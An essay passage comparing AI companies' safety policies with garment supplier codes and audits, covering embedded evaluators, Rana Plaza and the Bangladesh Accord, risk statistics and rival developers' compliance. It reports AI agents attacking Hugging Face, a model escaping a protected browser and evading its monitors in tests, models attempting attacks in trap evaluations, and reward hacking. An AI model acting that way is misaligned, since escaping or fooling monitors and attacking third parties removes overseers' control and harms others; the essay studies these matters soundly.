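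METR's work was fairly close to the second level of assurance in length and access, but it examined one kind of risk, not whether Anthropic had kept every promise in its policy. A lapse in the security of model weights, for example, could have gone unnoticed during its review.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI followed with a narrower programme. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to give independent evaluators access like that of employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in September that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors made them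 public. A delay is sensible when the problem is a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it would mostly protect the company when the problem is a broken promise.

Apollo Research and Transluce each have a limited task. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study in which six of its people will examine whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. They will look at training and at the use of models inside the company, which pre-release tests would miss. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own evaluations detect behaviour such as deception. That review might uncover a poor evaluation, but noticing that one is missing would depend more on chance.

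Von Arx, who had helped expose the activity on the German wiki, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for this work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to other employees.

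OpenAI's assessors have less freedom in this one respect than ordinary social auditors, who could interview a sample of garment workers in confidence. Those interviews were flawed, because managers coached some of the workers. But a company that knows which employees have talked to an assessor could discourage frank answers without coaching anyone.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, but concluded that it fell short of Altman's promise. Critics could make this comparison because Altman had made his promise publicly and the assessors published some of the terms of their work. Apollo insisted on being free to explain the conditions and limits of its work, so if OpenAI refused it something important, Apollo could presumably say so, and outsiders would at least know what nobody had examined.

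### How independent the evaluators are

The auditors who inspected factories depended on the companies that hired them. METR avoids the most obvious part of that problem because it is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

| | Typical social auditor | METR at Anthropic |
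|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The brand or the factory | Donors |
| Length of visit | A few days | Eleven weeks |
| Access to people | A sample of workers | About fifteen interviews with staff |
| Report | Usually private | Public, with redactions |
| Power to impose changes | None | None |

This comparison slightly favors AI because it sets one of the best arrangements in AI against an ordinary one in apparel. METR's terms may not carry over to commercial evaluators, who need income. Brundage and colleagues would allow companies to pay for the two lower levels of audit, with disclosure of the terms, and require other funding only from the third level up. The second level would be a great advance on what most developers accept today, but its auditors could have the same reason to please a client as garment auditors had.

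METR needs Anthropic's permission to evaluate its models, even though it doesn't need Anthropic's money. An auditing firm that lost one factory could look for work at thousands of others. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so an evaluator would have little left to evaluate if two or three of them stopped inviting it. It might soften its criticism to keep its access, even if no company pays it. There is no good evidence yet that any evaluator has done so, and METR's willingness to question Anthropic's judgement about its threshold is some evidence against the worry.

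Publicity may also protect an embedded evaluator better than it protected a social auditor. A brand could replace its auditors without anyone noticing, but if Anthropic asked METR to leave after a critical report, newspapers would probably cover it. Publicity protects only evaluators who are well known and free to say why they left.

Developers can currently decide whether to admit evaluators and what to show them, and Anthropic and OpenAI are only two of the twelve companies with published policies. At other companies, a skipped evaluation could easily stay secret unless an employee spoke up. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 would make it harder for large developers to keep outsiders away, but to catch a company that was hiding something, the auditors would have to choose for themselves which records to inspect.

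## How can a policy be judged before the harm it guards against has happened?

An auditor can judge a rule against continuing harm by its results, for example by checking whether workers got their overtime pay. Nobody can judge an AI safety policy that way, even with access to all the company's records, because the catastrophes it is meant to prevent have not happened. This probably makes AI safety policies less likely to hold than a supplier code's rules on pay and hours. Clothing factories also posed risks of future harm, such as fires and building collapses, but most brands accepted binding safety rules only after the Rana Plaza building collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people.

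### Sixty payslips and three quiet years

Suppose a factory underpays one worker in twenty and an inspector draws 60 payslips at random. Each payslip has a 95 percent chance of being in order, so the chance that all 60 are in order is

0.95^60 ≈ 4.6%.

The inspector therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one underpaid worker, and can return a year later to see whether anything has improved. This calculation assumes the payslips are accurate, but if they are false, someone can still ask the workers what they were paid.

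The same reasoning gives a much weaker result for AI. Suppose twelve developers have each worked under a safety policy for three years and none has caused a catastrophe. That makes 36 developer-years. Let p be the chance that any one developer causes a catastrophe in a given year. The highest p that the clean record can't rule out, at 95 percent confidence, comes from

(1 − p)^36 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 8%.

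If each of the twelve developers ran an 8 percent risk of catastrophe a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe each year would be about 63 percent. The actual risk may be nowhere near that high, but three years without a catastrophe are not good evidence that it is low, and collecting good evidence this way would take a very long time.

| Time without a catastrophe | Developer-years | Highest yearly risk per developer not ruled out |
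|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 | 22% |
| 3 years | 36 | 8% |
| 10 years | 120 | 2.5% |
| 25 years | 300 | 1% |

These figures assume that every developer runs the same risk, that one developer's outcome doesn't affect another's, and that people would notice a catastrophe and know that AI had caused it. They also assume that the risk stays constant, which is the most doubtful of these because the models keep getting more capable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reported that even the company's most advanced models, without any safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. If that was right, the earlier years would have passed without a catastrophe even if there had been no policies. If only the latest year is relevant, the limit rises from 8 percent to 22 percent. The count of 36 is also too high, since several of the twelve companies adopted their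 policies well after 2023.

### A certificate three weeks before a fire

Inspectors can judge the risk of some harms before they happen by looking for their causes. For example, they can see that a locked fire exit is dangerous before there is a fire. Supplier codes covered such hazards, so they should have had a fair chance of preventing disasters.

The fire at Ali Enterprises shows how badly an audit can fail. The factory, in Karachi, Pakistan, made clothes largely for the German discount retailer KiK. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, it was certified on 20 August 2012 under SA8000, a labour standard that requires a safe workplace. On 11 September, a fire killed more than 250 people there. The building had no fire alarms, two exits on the second floor were permanently locked, and an illegally built wooden mezzanine burned quickly and blocked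 the stairs.

RINA, the Italian company responsible for the certificate, had never visited the factory. It had passed the job to a local firm that lacked accreditation for SA8000. Survivors said they had to lie to auditors about their working conditions or lose their jobs. KiK had also commissioned its own checks. In a statement in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, it said that an independent firm had audited the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire safety problems remained.

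Victims' families and campaigners later complained about RINA under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. According to the OECD, RINA answered that it had followed the accreditation rules. Either those rules allowed an auditor to approve a factory with locked exits, or the people supervising the auditors failed to notice in time that RINA had broken them. The Italy National Contact Point (2020), the government office that handled the complaint, recommended a "humanitarian gesture" towards the families, without any admission of liability.

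At Rana Plaza, a building outside Dhaka that housed several garment factories, the main problem was that the auditors were checking other things. *Lost in Translation* (Doorey, 2025) describes the audits that Loblaw, Canada's largest retailer, commissioned at a supplier called New Wave, which worked on the illegally built fifth and seventh floors. In 2011 and 2012 the auditing firm Bureau Veritas reported 30 violations of Loblaw's code there, including a failure to produce a business licence, and Loblaw didn't follow up on any of them.

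Loblaw had chosen a "basic audit" that did not cover the building's structure, though one report included photographs of the illegal floors. Another firm, TÜV Rheinland, audited a different factory in the building a few months before the collapse, according to ECCHR's *More for show than safety*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry* reports that TÜV Rheinland said nobody had asked it to inspect the structure.

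The narrow audits also helped the companies in court. Victims sued Loblaw and Bureau Veritas in Ontario and lost. Apparel Insider's *Canadian court dismisses Rana Plaza class action* reports that one reason was that Bureau Veritas had never undertaken to inspect the structure and so owed the workers no duty of care. A company that checks less may therefore be safer from lawsuits.

AI developers also choose the scope of their tests. OpenAI's framework tracks dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company left nuclear weapons for further research, partly because much of the relevant information is classified. That is a sensible reason, but a model that passes every test in these areas could still be dangerous in another, just as a factory with perfect payslips could have weak columns.

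### What the Bangladesh Accord changed

Brands had plenty of warning before Rana Plaza. Doorey lists two other buildings with garment factories that collapsed in similar conditions, killing 65 people in 2005 and 22 in 2006. Fires at two more factories killed 21 workers in February 2010 and 29 that December. The brands did little in response, according to *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013) by Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network, two groups that helped negotiate the agreement. At a meeting shortly before the December fire, the brands mainly reported more electrical inspections.

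By March 2012 unions and campaigners had a binding agreement ready, with most of the terms that brands would accept a year later. PVH, which owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, signed it that month, and the German retailer Tchibo signed a similar text in September. The agreement needed four large buyers to start, but no others signed, even after a fire at the Tazreen factory in Dhaka killed at least 112 workers in November. Walmart, Tesco, Carrefour and Migros instead put forward a vaguer plan of their own.

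After five disasters that killed about 250 people, campaigners had a good text but only two signatures on it. Rana Plaza then collapsed on 24 April 2013. On 13 May H&M, the largest buyer of clothes from Bangladesh, announced that it would sign a revised version of the text, now called the Bangladesh Accord, and almost forty companies followed within days. The death toll was probably not the only reason for the change. Many companies may have been waiting for a large competitor to go first.

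The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) dealt with several of the weaknesses that had made ordinary supplier codes so ineffective.

| | Typical supplier code | Bangladesh Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Auditors whom the brand or factory hires | Specialists under an independent safety inspector |
| Reports | Usually private | Public within six weeks |
| Repairs | A plan agreed with the factory | A mandatory schedule with deadlines |
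| Cost of repairs | Mostly the factory's problem | Brands must agree terms that make repairs affordable |
| If a brand breaks its promise | Usually nothing | Binding arbitration that courts can enforce |

Brands also had to make their suppliers respect a worker's right to refuse to enter an unsafe building. At Rana Plaza, managers had ordered New Wave's workers back inside despite public warnings that it was unsafe.

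The Accord's inspectors could tell whether they were succeeding without waiting for another collapse. Engineers know roughly how much weight a concrete column can bear, because they have tested columns and studied many buildings that fell down. The inspectors could therefore list the faults in each factory and count how many the owner had repaired. Counting collapses would have been much less informative. Bangladesh had three such collapses in the nine years from 2005 to 2013, or one every three years on average. At that rate, there was about a 19 percent chance that the Accord's first five years would pass without a collapse even if the inspectors achieved nothing.

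By 2019, according to the Accord, factories had completed roughly nine in ten of the repairs identified in the first inspections. International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* says that the number of signatory brands grew to 220 by July 2015 and that the programme helped make workplaces safer for over two million workers. The number of repairs is better evidence of safety than the number of signatures, though both come from the organisation itself. Unions also used the arbitration clause to bring cases against two brands, and both settled, one for $2.3 million in January 2018.

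The original agreement ended in 2018 and a transitional one replaced it. In June 2020 the RMG Sustainability Council, a Bangladeshi body run by brands, factory owners and unions, took over the inspections. Brands and unions signed a wider International Accord in 2021 that kept binding commitments, and later extended the model to Pakistan, where Ali Enterprises had burned down.

Critics have found several gaps in the arrangement. Walmart and Gap stayed out of the 2013 agreement and set up a separate programme. Brands that signed had to maintain their orders only where this was "commercially viable", which left them some room to avoid this commitment. Some labour campaigners worried about giving factory owners partial control of the Council, because the original steering committee had consisted of brands and unions with a neutral chair.

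Inspections could also miss hazards. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Failing workers by design* describes the Multifabs factory, where more than 40 faults remained uncorrected in August 2016. A boiler there later exploded. The Accord, the best safety programme in the industry, had not covered boilers, and its staff began a trial of boiler inspections only after the explosion.

### How OpenAI handled a "critical" model

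AI developers have no equivalent of the tables engineers use for the strength of concrete. In its framework, OpenAI classes an ability as "Critical" if it could cause severe harm in a new way with no ready precedent. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A policy for such harms has to rely on tests and arguments about what might happen.

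OpenAI first had to apply the Critical threshold in August 2026. A model reaches this threshold for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached the threshold.

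On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that failed to meet new, stricter security controls. It also extended its automatic monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent.

Part of the slowdown had a different cause. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the July attack on Hugging Face, which involved models other than Astra. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical. In tests, the model had broken out of a well-protected browser and taken control of the computer running it. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning.

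Whether OpenAI followed its policy depends largely on the word "specified". By the time of release, the company had described a long list of controls, so it could argue that it had specified them. But the 2025 framework contains no Critical standard to compare them with. OpenAI was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model, but it probably had one before the update was finished. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't define how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

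OpenAI made sacrifices before Astra had hurt anyone. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and it reported delays to its research. This compares well with Loblaw, which received a list of 30 violations and did nothing. It is hard to say how much of OpenAI's response was due to the policy, because the company had just discovered that its own agents had attacked a third party.

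The tests of Astra gave some grounds for confidence. OpenAI built traps based on the Hugging Face attack. They gave a model very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. In one way such tests are better than a building inspection, because an inspector cannot build 300 copies of a factory and load them until they collapse.

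But a perfect score has the same statistical weakness as three quiet years. A model that passes all of 300 independent tests could still fail about 1 percent of the time, and an agent that carries out millions of tasks would have many chances to fail. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way when it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI acknowledged in a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to try.

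Outsiders therefore have to judge whether a company's argument is convincing. That August, Anthropic concluded that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A careful reader could find mistakes in such a report, but couldn't check its conclusion as simply as an inspector checks a payslip.

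### Whether smaller incidents can be warning enough

OpenAI's reaction to the Hugging Face attack suggests that an AI company can learn from an incident in which nobody dies. Before the attack, OpenAI did not monitor all the training and testing in which models used tools. Afterwards, it required monitoring of every such run by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The Accord's staff similarly began to inspect boilers, but only after people had been hurt.

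Brands also changed some of their own practices after the smaller disasters in Bangladesh, but they wouldn't make binding commitments. The White House Accord, which followed the AI incidents of 2026, has no penalties either, so on this point AI companies look rather like the brands of 2010 to 2012. Campaigners who want a stronger agreement would be wise to have a text ready, as the unions did in Bangladesh. Without that text, brands could hardly have signed within a month of the collapse.

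The law gives more reason for optimism. California and the European Union made parts of AI safety policies binding before any AI catastrophe, whereas most brands accepted binding rules on building safety only after Rana Plaza. The AI laws have weaknesses, but lawmakers can strengthen an existing law more easily than they can pass a new one.

A smaller incident is useful mainly as a warning of similar ones. When agents break into websites, a developer can learn to secure its test environments, but it learns little about whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus. If companies reported every escape and near miss, outsiders could at least count some failures, as they count underpaid workers in factories, and see whether those failures were becoming rarer.

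Waiting for a larger disaster would be a much worse way to learn. After Rana Plaza, brands could still inspect and repair the other factories. Governments and companies might be able to respond the same way to an AI disaster on that scale, but OpenAI chose its tracked risks partly because their harm would be immediate or irreversible, so an agreement signed a month after the worst of these harms could be useless.

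Campaigners may also find it hard to keep up the pressure when they can't point to victims. Psychologists have often found that people give more to help one named person than a large number of strangers, though replications have had mixed results. The garment campaigns suggest that identifiable victims help but are not enough. The workers who died at Tazreen had names and families, but no new brand signed after their deaths. Shahida Parveen, whose husband died at Ali Enterprises, started a petition for long-term compensation from KiK, but the families were still waiting for that compensation three years after the fire.

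The AI laws show that politicians will sometimes act without identifiable victims. It may be harder to make a company keep an expensive promise for years on behalf of people nobody can name. The incidents listed in Koch (2026), *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, mostly affected websites and computer systems. Two years after the Karachi fire, supporters of the dead workers' families were holding vigils in Germany, KiK's home market. A developer that quietly drops a safety test is unlikely to face anything similar, because nobody can know yet whom the test would have saved.

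## Does one company's compliance help if its rivals do not comply?

One AI developer's compliance lowers the risk of a catastrophe even if its rivals ignore their own policies. But the reduction may be small, and it could disappear if the rivals respond by taking more risks. A brand that improves conditions in its factories helps the workers there whatever other brands do, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm everyone, whichever company caused it. An AI developer can therefore argue, sometimes reasonably, that complying would achieve nothing, which probably makes companies less likely to keep to an expensive AI safety policy than to a supplier code.

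A factory that pays more may lose its orders to a cheaper one, and its workers may then be worse off. But Harrison and Scorse found no significant effect on employment when anti-sweatshop campaigns raised pay in Indonesia.

### The comparison with cage-free eggs

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first safety policy, argued in a July 2025 podcast interview that partial compliance is well worth having (80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*). He isn't neutral, since he works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

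Karnofsky used to run Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for campaigns against caging hens. When the foundation started this work, many activists were handing out leaflets urging people to go vegan, or protesting with fake blood. The campaigners it funded instead asked grocers and fast food companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. Companies agreed quickly, especially once others had. Karnofsky guessed that about half or more had kept their pledges, and still called this probably the foundation's most successful programme.

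He suggested looking for similar measures in AI that cost a company little and reduce the risk by a worthwhile amount. He expected AI companies to be more willing to ignore protesters than food companies are, and thought more of the work would go into inventing the measures. He also said the risk from AI could not become low without government rules that bind everyone.

One objection is that campaigns about eggs and AI differ in how many companies have to comply. A grocer that buys cage-free eggs for only a few months still spares some hens, but an AI developer that drops its safeguards for a few months might cause a catastrophe that undoes everything the other developers achieved. If so, AI campaigners succeed only if every developer complies and keeps complying.

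### Five developers

The objection is partly a claim about numbers. Suppose five developers each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%.

If one developer follows its policy so well that its own risk falls to zero, the total becomes

1 − 0.98^4 ≈ 7.8%.

In that case, one company has removed close to a fifth of the risk even though the other four did nothing. Real policies won't work that well, but a policy that halved the company's risk would still remove nearly a tenth of the total.

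The result is very different if the developers are extremely dangerous.

| Yearly risk from each developer | Total with five | Total after one complies | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.6% | 7.8% | 1.8 points |
| 20% | 67.2% | 59.0% | 8.2 points |
| 50% | 96.9% | 93.8% | 3.1 points |
| 90% | 99.999% | 99.99% | 0.009 points |

If p is the risk from each developer, one developer's compliance reduces the total risk by p × (1 − p)^4, the chance that it would have caused a catastrophe and the other four would not. If p is 90 percent, the objection is right because one of the others would almost certainly have caused a catastrophe anyway, but at 2 percent it is mostly wrong because the others probably would not have.

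The objection that one company's compliance changes little becomes more persuasive over longer periods. If the risks stay the same every year, the chance of a catastrophe within 30 years is about 95 percent with five careless developers and still 91 percent with four. The first catastrophe would come after about 13 years on average with four, compared with about 10 with five. One company's compliance would therefore mainly delay a catastrophe, which is valuable if people use the extra time to make the remaining developers safer.

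### Harms that need only one careless developer

This calculation suits the danger that a model escapes its developer's control, because each developer's models are a separate source of that danger. It suits deliberate misuse much less well, because if only four of the five developers block requests for help with a biological weapon, an attacker can still use the fifth developer's model.

Compliance by four AI developers is still useful if a fifth, which does not comply, has less advanced models. If the fifth is six months behind, the others' safeguards keep the most dangerous AI assistance out of reach for about six months, which might be long enough to prepare some defences.

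Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, raised a version of this worry with Karnofsky, who replied that the side with more resources usually wins. He pointed out that criminals ignore rules that bind the police, yet most countries have not collapsed into lawlessness. He said that if the leading companies took reasonable precautions, their AI systems could help detect and stop dangerous ones built by careless companies. He conceded that biological weapons might be an exception, though so far only in theory, and that there would be a problem if the careless companies were ahead.

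The police comparison is fairly encouraging about hacking. For example, Hugging Face used AI tools to spot the attack by OpenAI's agents, and victims can often repair their systems afterwards. The comparison is less encouraging about a virus, which could kill many people before anyone made a vaccine. Karnofsky's argument also gives careful companies a reason to stay ahead, which may conflict with being careful.

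### How rivals might react

So far the other four developers have carried on as before, but one company's compliance might change what they do. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, it feared that careless rivals would set the pace and that responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research.

A small change in the rivals' behaviour would be enough to cancel the gain:

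| What happens | Risk from each of the other four | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody complies | 2% | 9.6% |
| One complies and the others don't change | 2% | 7.8% |
| One complies and the others become more careless | 2.5% | 9.6% |
| One complies and the others copy some of its methods | 1.5% | 5.9% |

In this example, a company's influence on its rivals matters about as much as its own compliance. That influence is much harder to measure, and people disagree even about whether it helps or harms.

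Karnofsky thinks many people building AI don't want to slow down. He predicted that if Anthropic left the race, its rivals would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit. He expected progress to slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his worries stopped working on AI.

In September 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). That makes it harder for any of them to say that its rivals have no interest in slowing down. But according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, yet their proposals depended on collaboration and, to some extent, on regulation. Profit, foreign competition and opposition from President Trump stood in the way.

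Karnofsky is more hopeful that safety methods will spread, because a developer can work on a measure until it is cheap and reliable, and then other companies have little reason to refuse it. He compares this with solar power, which needed years of research before it could compete with coal. His example from AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers.

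Supplier codes spread widely in the apparel industry, but factory conditions improved much less. This suggests that counting AI companies' safety policies is a poor way to tell whether safer practices have spread. It would be more informative to count how many developers have adopted a particular safeguard and to test whether it works.

### What compliance costs

Sewing workers' wages usually make up only a few percent of a garment's retail price. Suppose they account for 60 cents, or 2 percent, of the price of a $30 shirt. Doubling them would add 60 cents to the cost of making it. If the factory, the brand and the shop all added their usual percentage markups, the shopper might pay $1.80 more, an increase of 6 percent. The brand might lose some sales, but it could estimate the loss in advance and reverse the decision later.

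Delaying a leading AI model costs more than complying with an apparel supplier code, and the developer can't know how much more. A developer that earns $24 billion a year might expect its next model to raise that by a quarter, or $500 million a month. If it delays the model for two months and its rivals wait too, it gives up about $1 billion. If its rivals don't wait, and a tenth of its customers leave for a year, it loses another $2.4 billion. Those customers may never come back, and a rival with a better model may use it to build the next one faster.

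| Decision | Cost in these examples | As a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| A brand doubles factory wages | $0.60 to $1.80 a shirt | 2% to 6% of the shirt's price |
| A developer delays for two months with its rivals | $1 billion | 4% of a year's revenue |
| A developer delays for two months alone | $3.4 billion or more | 14% of a year's revenue or more |

These figures are invented, apart from the rough share for wages, but they illustrate why AI developers talk so much about one another. Most of the loss from the delay comes from what rivals do in the meantime. A higher minimum wage likewise has an advantage over a voluntary rise, because a factory's local competitors have to pay it too.

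Measures that take little money or effort avoid much of this problem, which is why Karnofsky concentrates on them. He describes one against "reward hacking", where a model cheats to appear to have done a task. Developers can tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable, then tell it not to cheat when people use it. The hope is that the model won't learn to cheat when someone has asked it not to, and he says the method apparently works to some extent. A company that tried this would lose little if its rivals refused to do the same.

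Low cost doesn't guarantee that companies will adopt a measure. Brands could have funded much better wages by raising prices slightly, but most didn't. Cheap AI safety measures may spread more easily than living wages did, because a developer can't leave a supplier to pay for them, but they would help little with dangers that only a long delay would reduce.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A delay hurts a developer much less when its rivals delay too, so a developer can promise to delay if they do. Anthropic's promise to match its rivals if they can all show that their models are safe is one example of what the company calls "competitor-contingent commitments".

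Some policies use the opposite condition, which releases a company from its promise when its rivals are careless. Karnofsky recalls that METR's original proposal had such a clause. A company without adequate safeguards could go ahead if its competitors were doing so with equally capable and equally unprotected models, as long as it was open about this. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic also warned in its earlier policies that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones. If all five developers in the example had a clause like this, one careless company could release the other four from their promises.

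A promise to stop if others stop is more useful than a promise to stop whatever happens, because it gives rivals something in return for being careful. It is also easier to believe, since the company would give up less by keeping it. Karnofsky argued that if all the leading companies had safety policies and continued only because they feared one another, they ought to be able to solve the problem.

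The main difficulty is that companies can wait a long time for someone to begin if each promises to act only when others do. The 2012 version of the Bangladesh Accord was to take effect only once enough companies had signed, and it was still two signatures short when Rana Plaza collapsed.

A company that will stop only if its rivals stop also has to know whether they have. Suppose all four of a developer's rivals have stopped, and the developer has an independent 90 percent chance of confirming this for each one. It would be able to confirm all four only about 66 percent of the time (0.9^4). In the remaining third of cases, a company that insisted on proof would continue even though everyone else had stopped. A company that didn't want to stop could probably find some doubt about at least one rival.

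Irving (2026) makes a related objection in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. A company can keep a conditional promise only by acting on ambiguous evidence about its competitors' intentions, which companies seldom do. He would prefer one leading developer to stop its research on more capable models first and resume if nobody followed. The developer could define the pause to suit its own teams, and move staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them. It would lose some of its lead, but everyone would know who had to act next.

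Irving was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who had argued that autumn against stopping unilaterally and raising awareness. According to his reply in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander's first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause agreed among the most safety-minded companies. If both fail, he wants those companies to still have the option of building dangerous AI as far ahead of their rivals as they can and using the lead to make it safer.

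Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this is the same plan as that of people who simply want their own side to win, because both groups believe they are the good ones and should therefore go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. The third plan has a practical weakness even if its supporters are sincere. If several companies each believe they are the careful one, each has a reason to speed up, and the lead that was supposed to allow time for safety work may never appear.

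Better inspection would make conditional promises easier to keep. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) starts his plan with embedded evaluators because they could verify any agreement to slow down. His second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and on limits to unchecked progress. He warns that some of this coordination is legally difficult and will need government support. The White House Accord gives the American companies a place to discuss such standards, though it doesn't oblige them to slow down.

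Even an agreement among all the American developers would leave out those in China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He proposes that the United States pause first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Amodei puts international coordination third in his plan and rejects a complete pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build the most powerful AI first.

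## Who can report a breach when the people at risk do not work there?

Employees can report that an AI company has broken its safety policy, but most of the people the policy protects work elsewhere and may not know they are at risk. A garment worker whose employer breaks a supplier code is harmed by the breach and also witnesses it, and can join with colleagues to bargain for better terms. Nobody at an AI company is in that position, which probably makes AI safety policies less likely to be followed than supplier codes. Many garment workers risked their jobs by speaking up, but AI researchers are scarce and can usually find other work, which reduces the disadvantage.

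### What workers knew and auditors missed

Workers' knowledge is especially valuable when a violation leaves no accurate record, for example when a manager sacks someone for organising a union but writes down another reason.

In *Corporate Social Responsibility and Freedom of Association Rights*, Anner (2012) examined how often auditors found violations of union rights. He coded all 805 factory audits that the Fair Labor Association carried out between 2002 and 2010 and compared them with two sets of investigations that began with complaints. The association investigated 19 complaints from outsiders, and the Worker Rights Consortium, a monitoring group founded with the support of unions and students, carried out 56 investigations.

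| Source | Number | Findings on union rights |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Labor Association audits | 805 | 5% of violations found |
| Complaints to the Fair Labor Association | 19 | 32% of violations found |
| Worker Rights Consortium investigations | 56 | Six times as likely as the audits to find a violation |

These figures somewhat exaggerate what the auditors missed. The auditors visited a random sample of factories, but complaints usually came from factories where something had already gone wrong. Anner also thinks workers' representatives complained about union rights partly because they cared most about those rights.

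Two comparisons that don't rely on complaints support the same conclusion. Independent experts rated Guatemala among the worst countries for labour rights, but the association's auditors found no violations of union rights there in those years. In Vietnam, the auditors found that the average factory had broken one of their 24 rules on union rights. Better Work, a programme of the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the World Bank, judged that every factory it inspected there failed to respect freedom of association.

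Auditors could miss such a violation even when they were looking for it, as they did after Russell Athletic closed its factory in Honduras. One firm studied documents at the parent company's headquarters in Kentucky and found no written evidence that Russell had closed the plant because of the union. A second firm went to Honduras, but it interviewed many workers in groups inside the factory, with a plant manager standing outside the door for part of the time. It reported no evidence of hostility to the union "beyond a shadow of doubt". Adrian Goldin, an ILO consultant, then criticised the second firm for giving the workers' testimony almost no weight, and concluded that the union was a significant reason for the closure. The association still accepted Russell's business explanation, and changed its position only after universities began to drop the company.

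Even when auditors found a violation of union rights, factories often left it uncorrected. By the association's own count, factories at least partly fixed 38.5 percent of these violations between 2007 and 2010, compared with an average of 72 percent for other kinds. The most common remedy auditors proposed was to write a policy. Anner found no case in which a violation of union rights led to a penalty.

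### A trial of worker safety committees

Workers' knowledge can also make a factory safer if managers have to listen to them. The best evidence is a randomised trial in Bangladesh, reported in Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024). After Rana Plaza, the government required every factory with at least 50 workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers. Few factories complied. Owners had resisted the law because they saw the committees as a step towards collective bargaining.

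Boudreau worked with the 29 buyers, including Walmart and Gap, that had formed their own safety programme instead of joining the Bangladesh Accord. The trial covered 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers, and each factory already had a committee, at least on paper. She randomly assigned 41 of them to a programme that made the committee do its job, while the other 43 were to receive it later. In the first group, the buyers' organisation trained some committee members for two days, approved a plan of meetings and safety checks, and monitored for six months whether the committee followed it. A factory that repeatedly failed to send evidence risked losing all 29 buyers.

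| Outcome | About 5 months after the start | About 10 months after the start |
|---|---|---|
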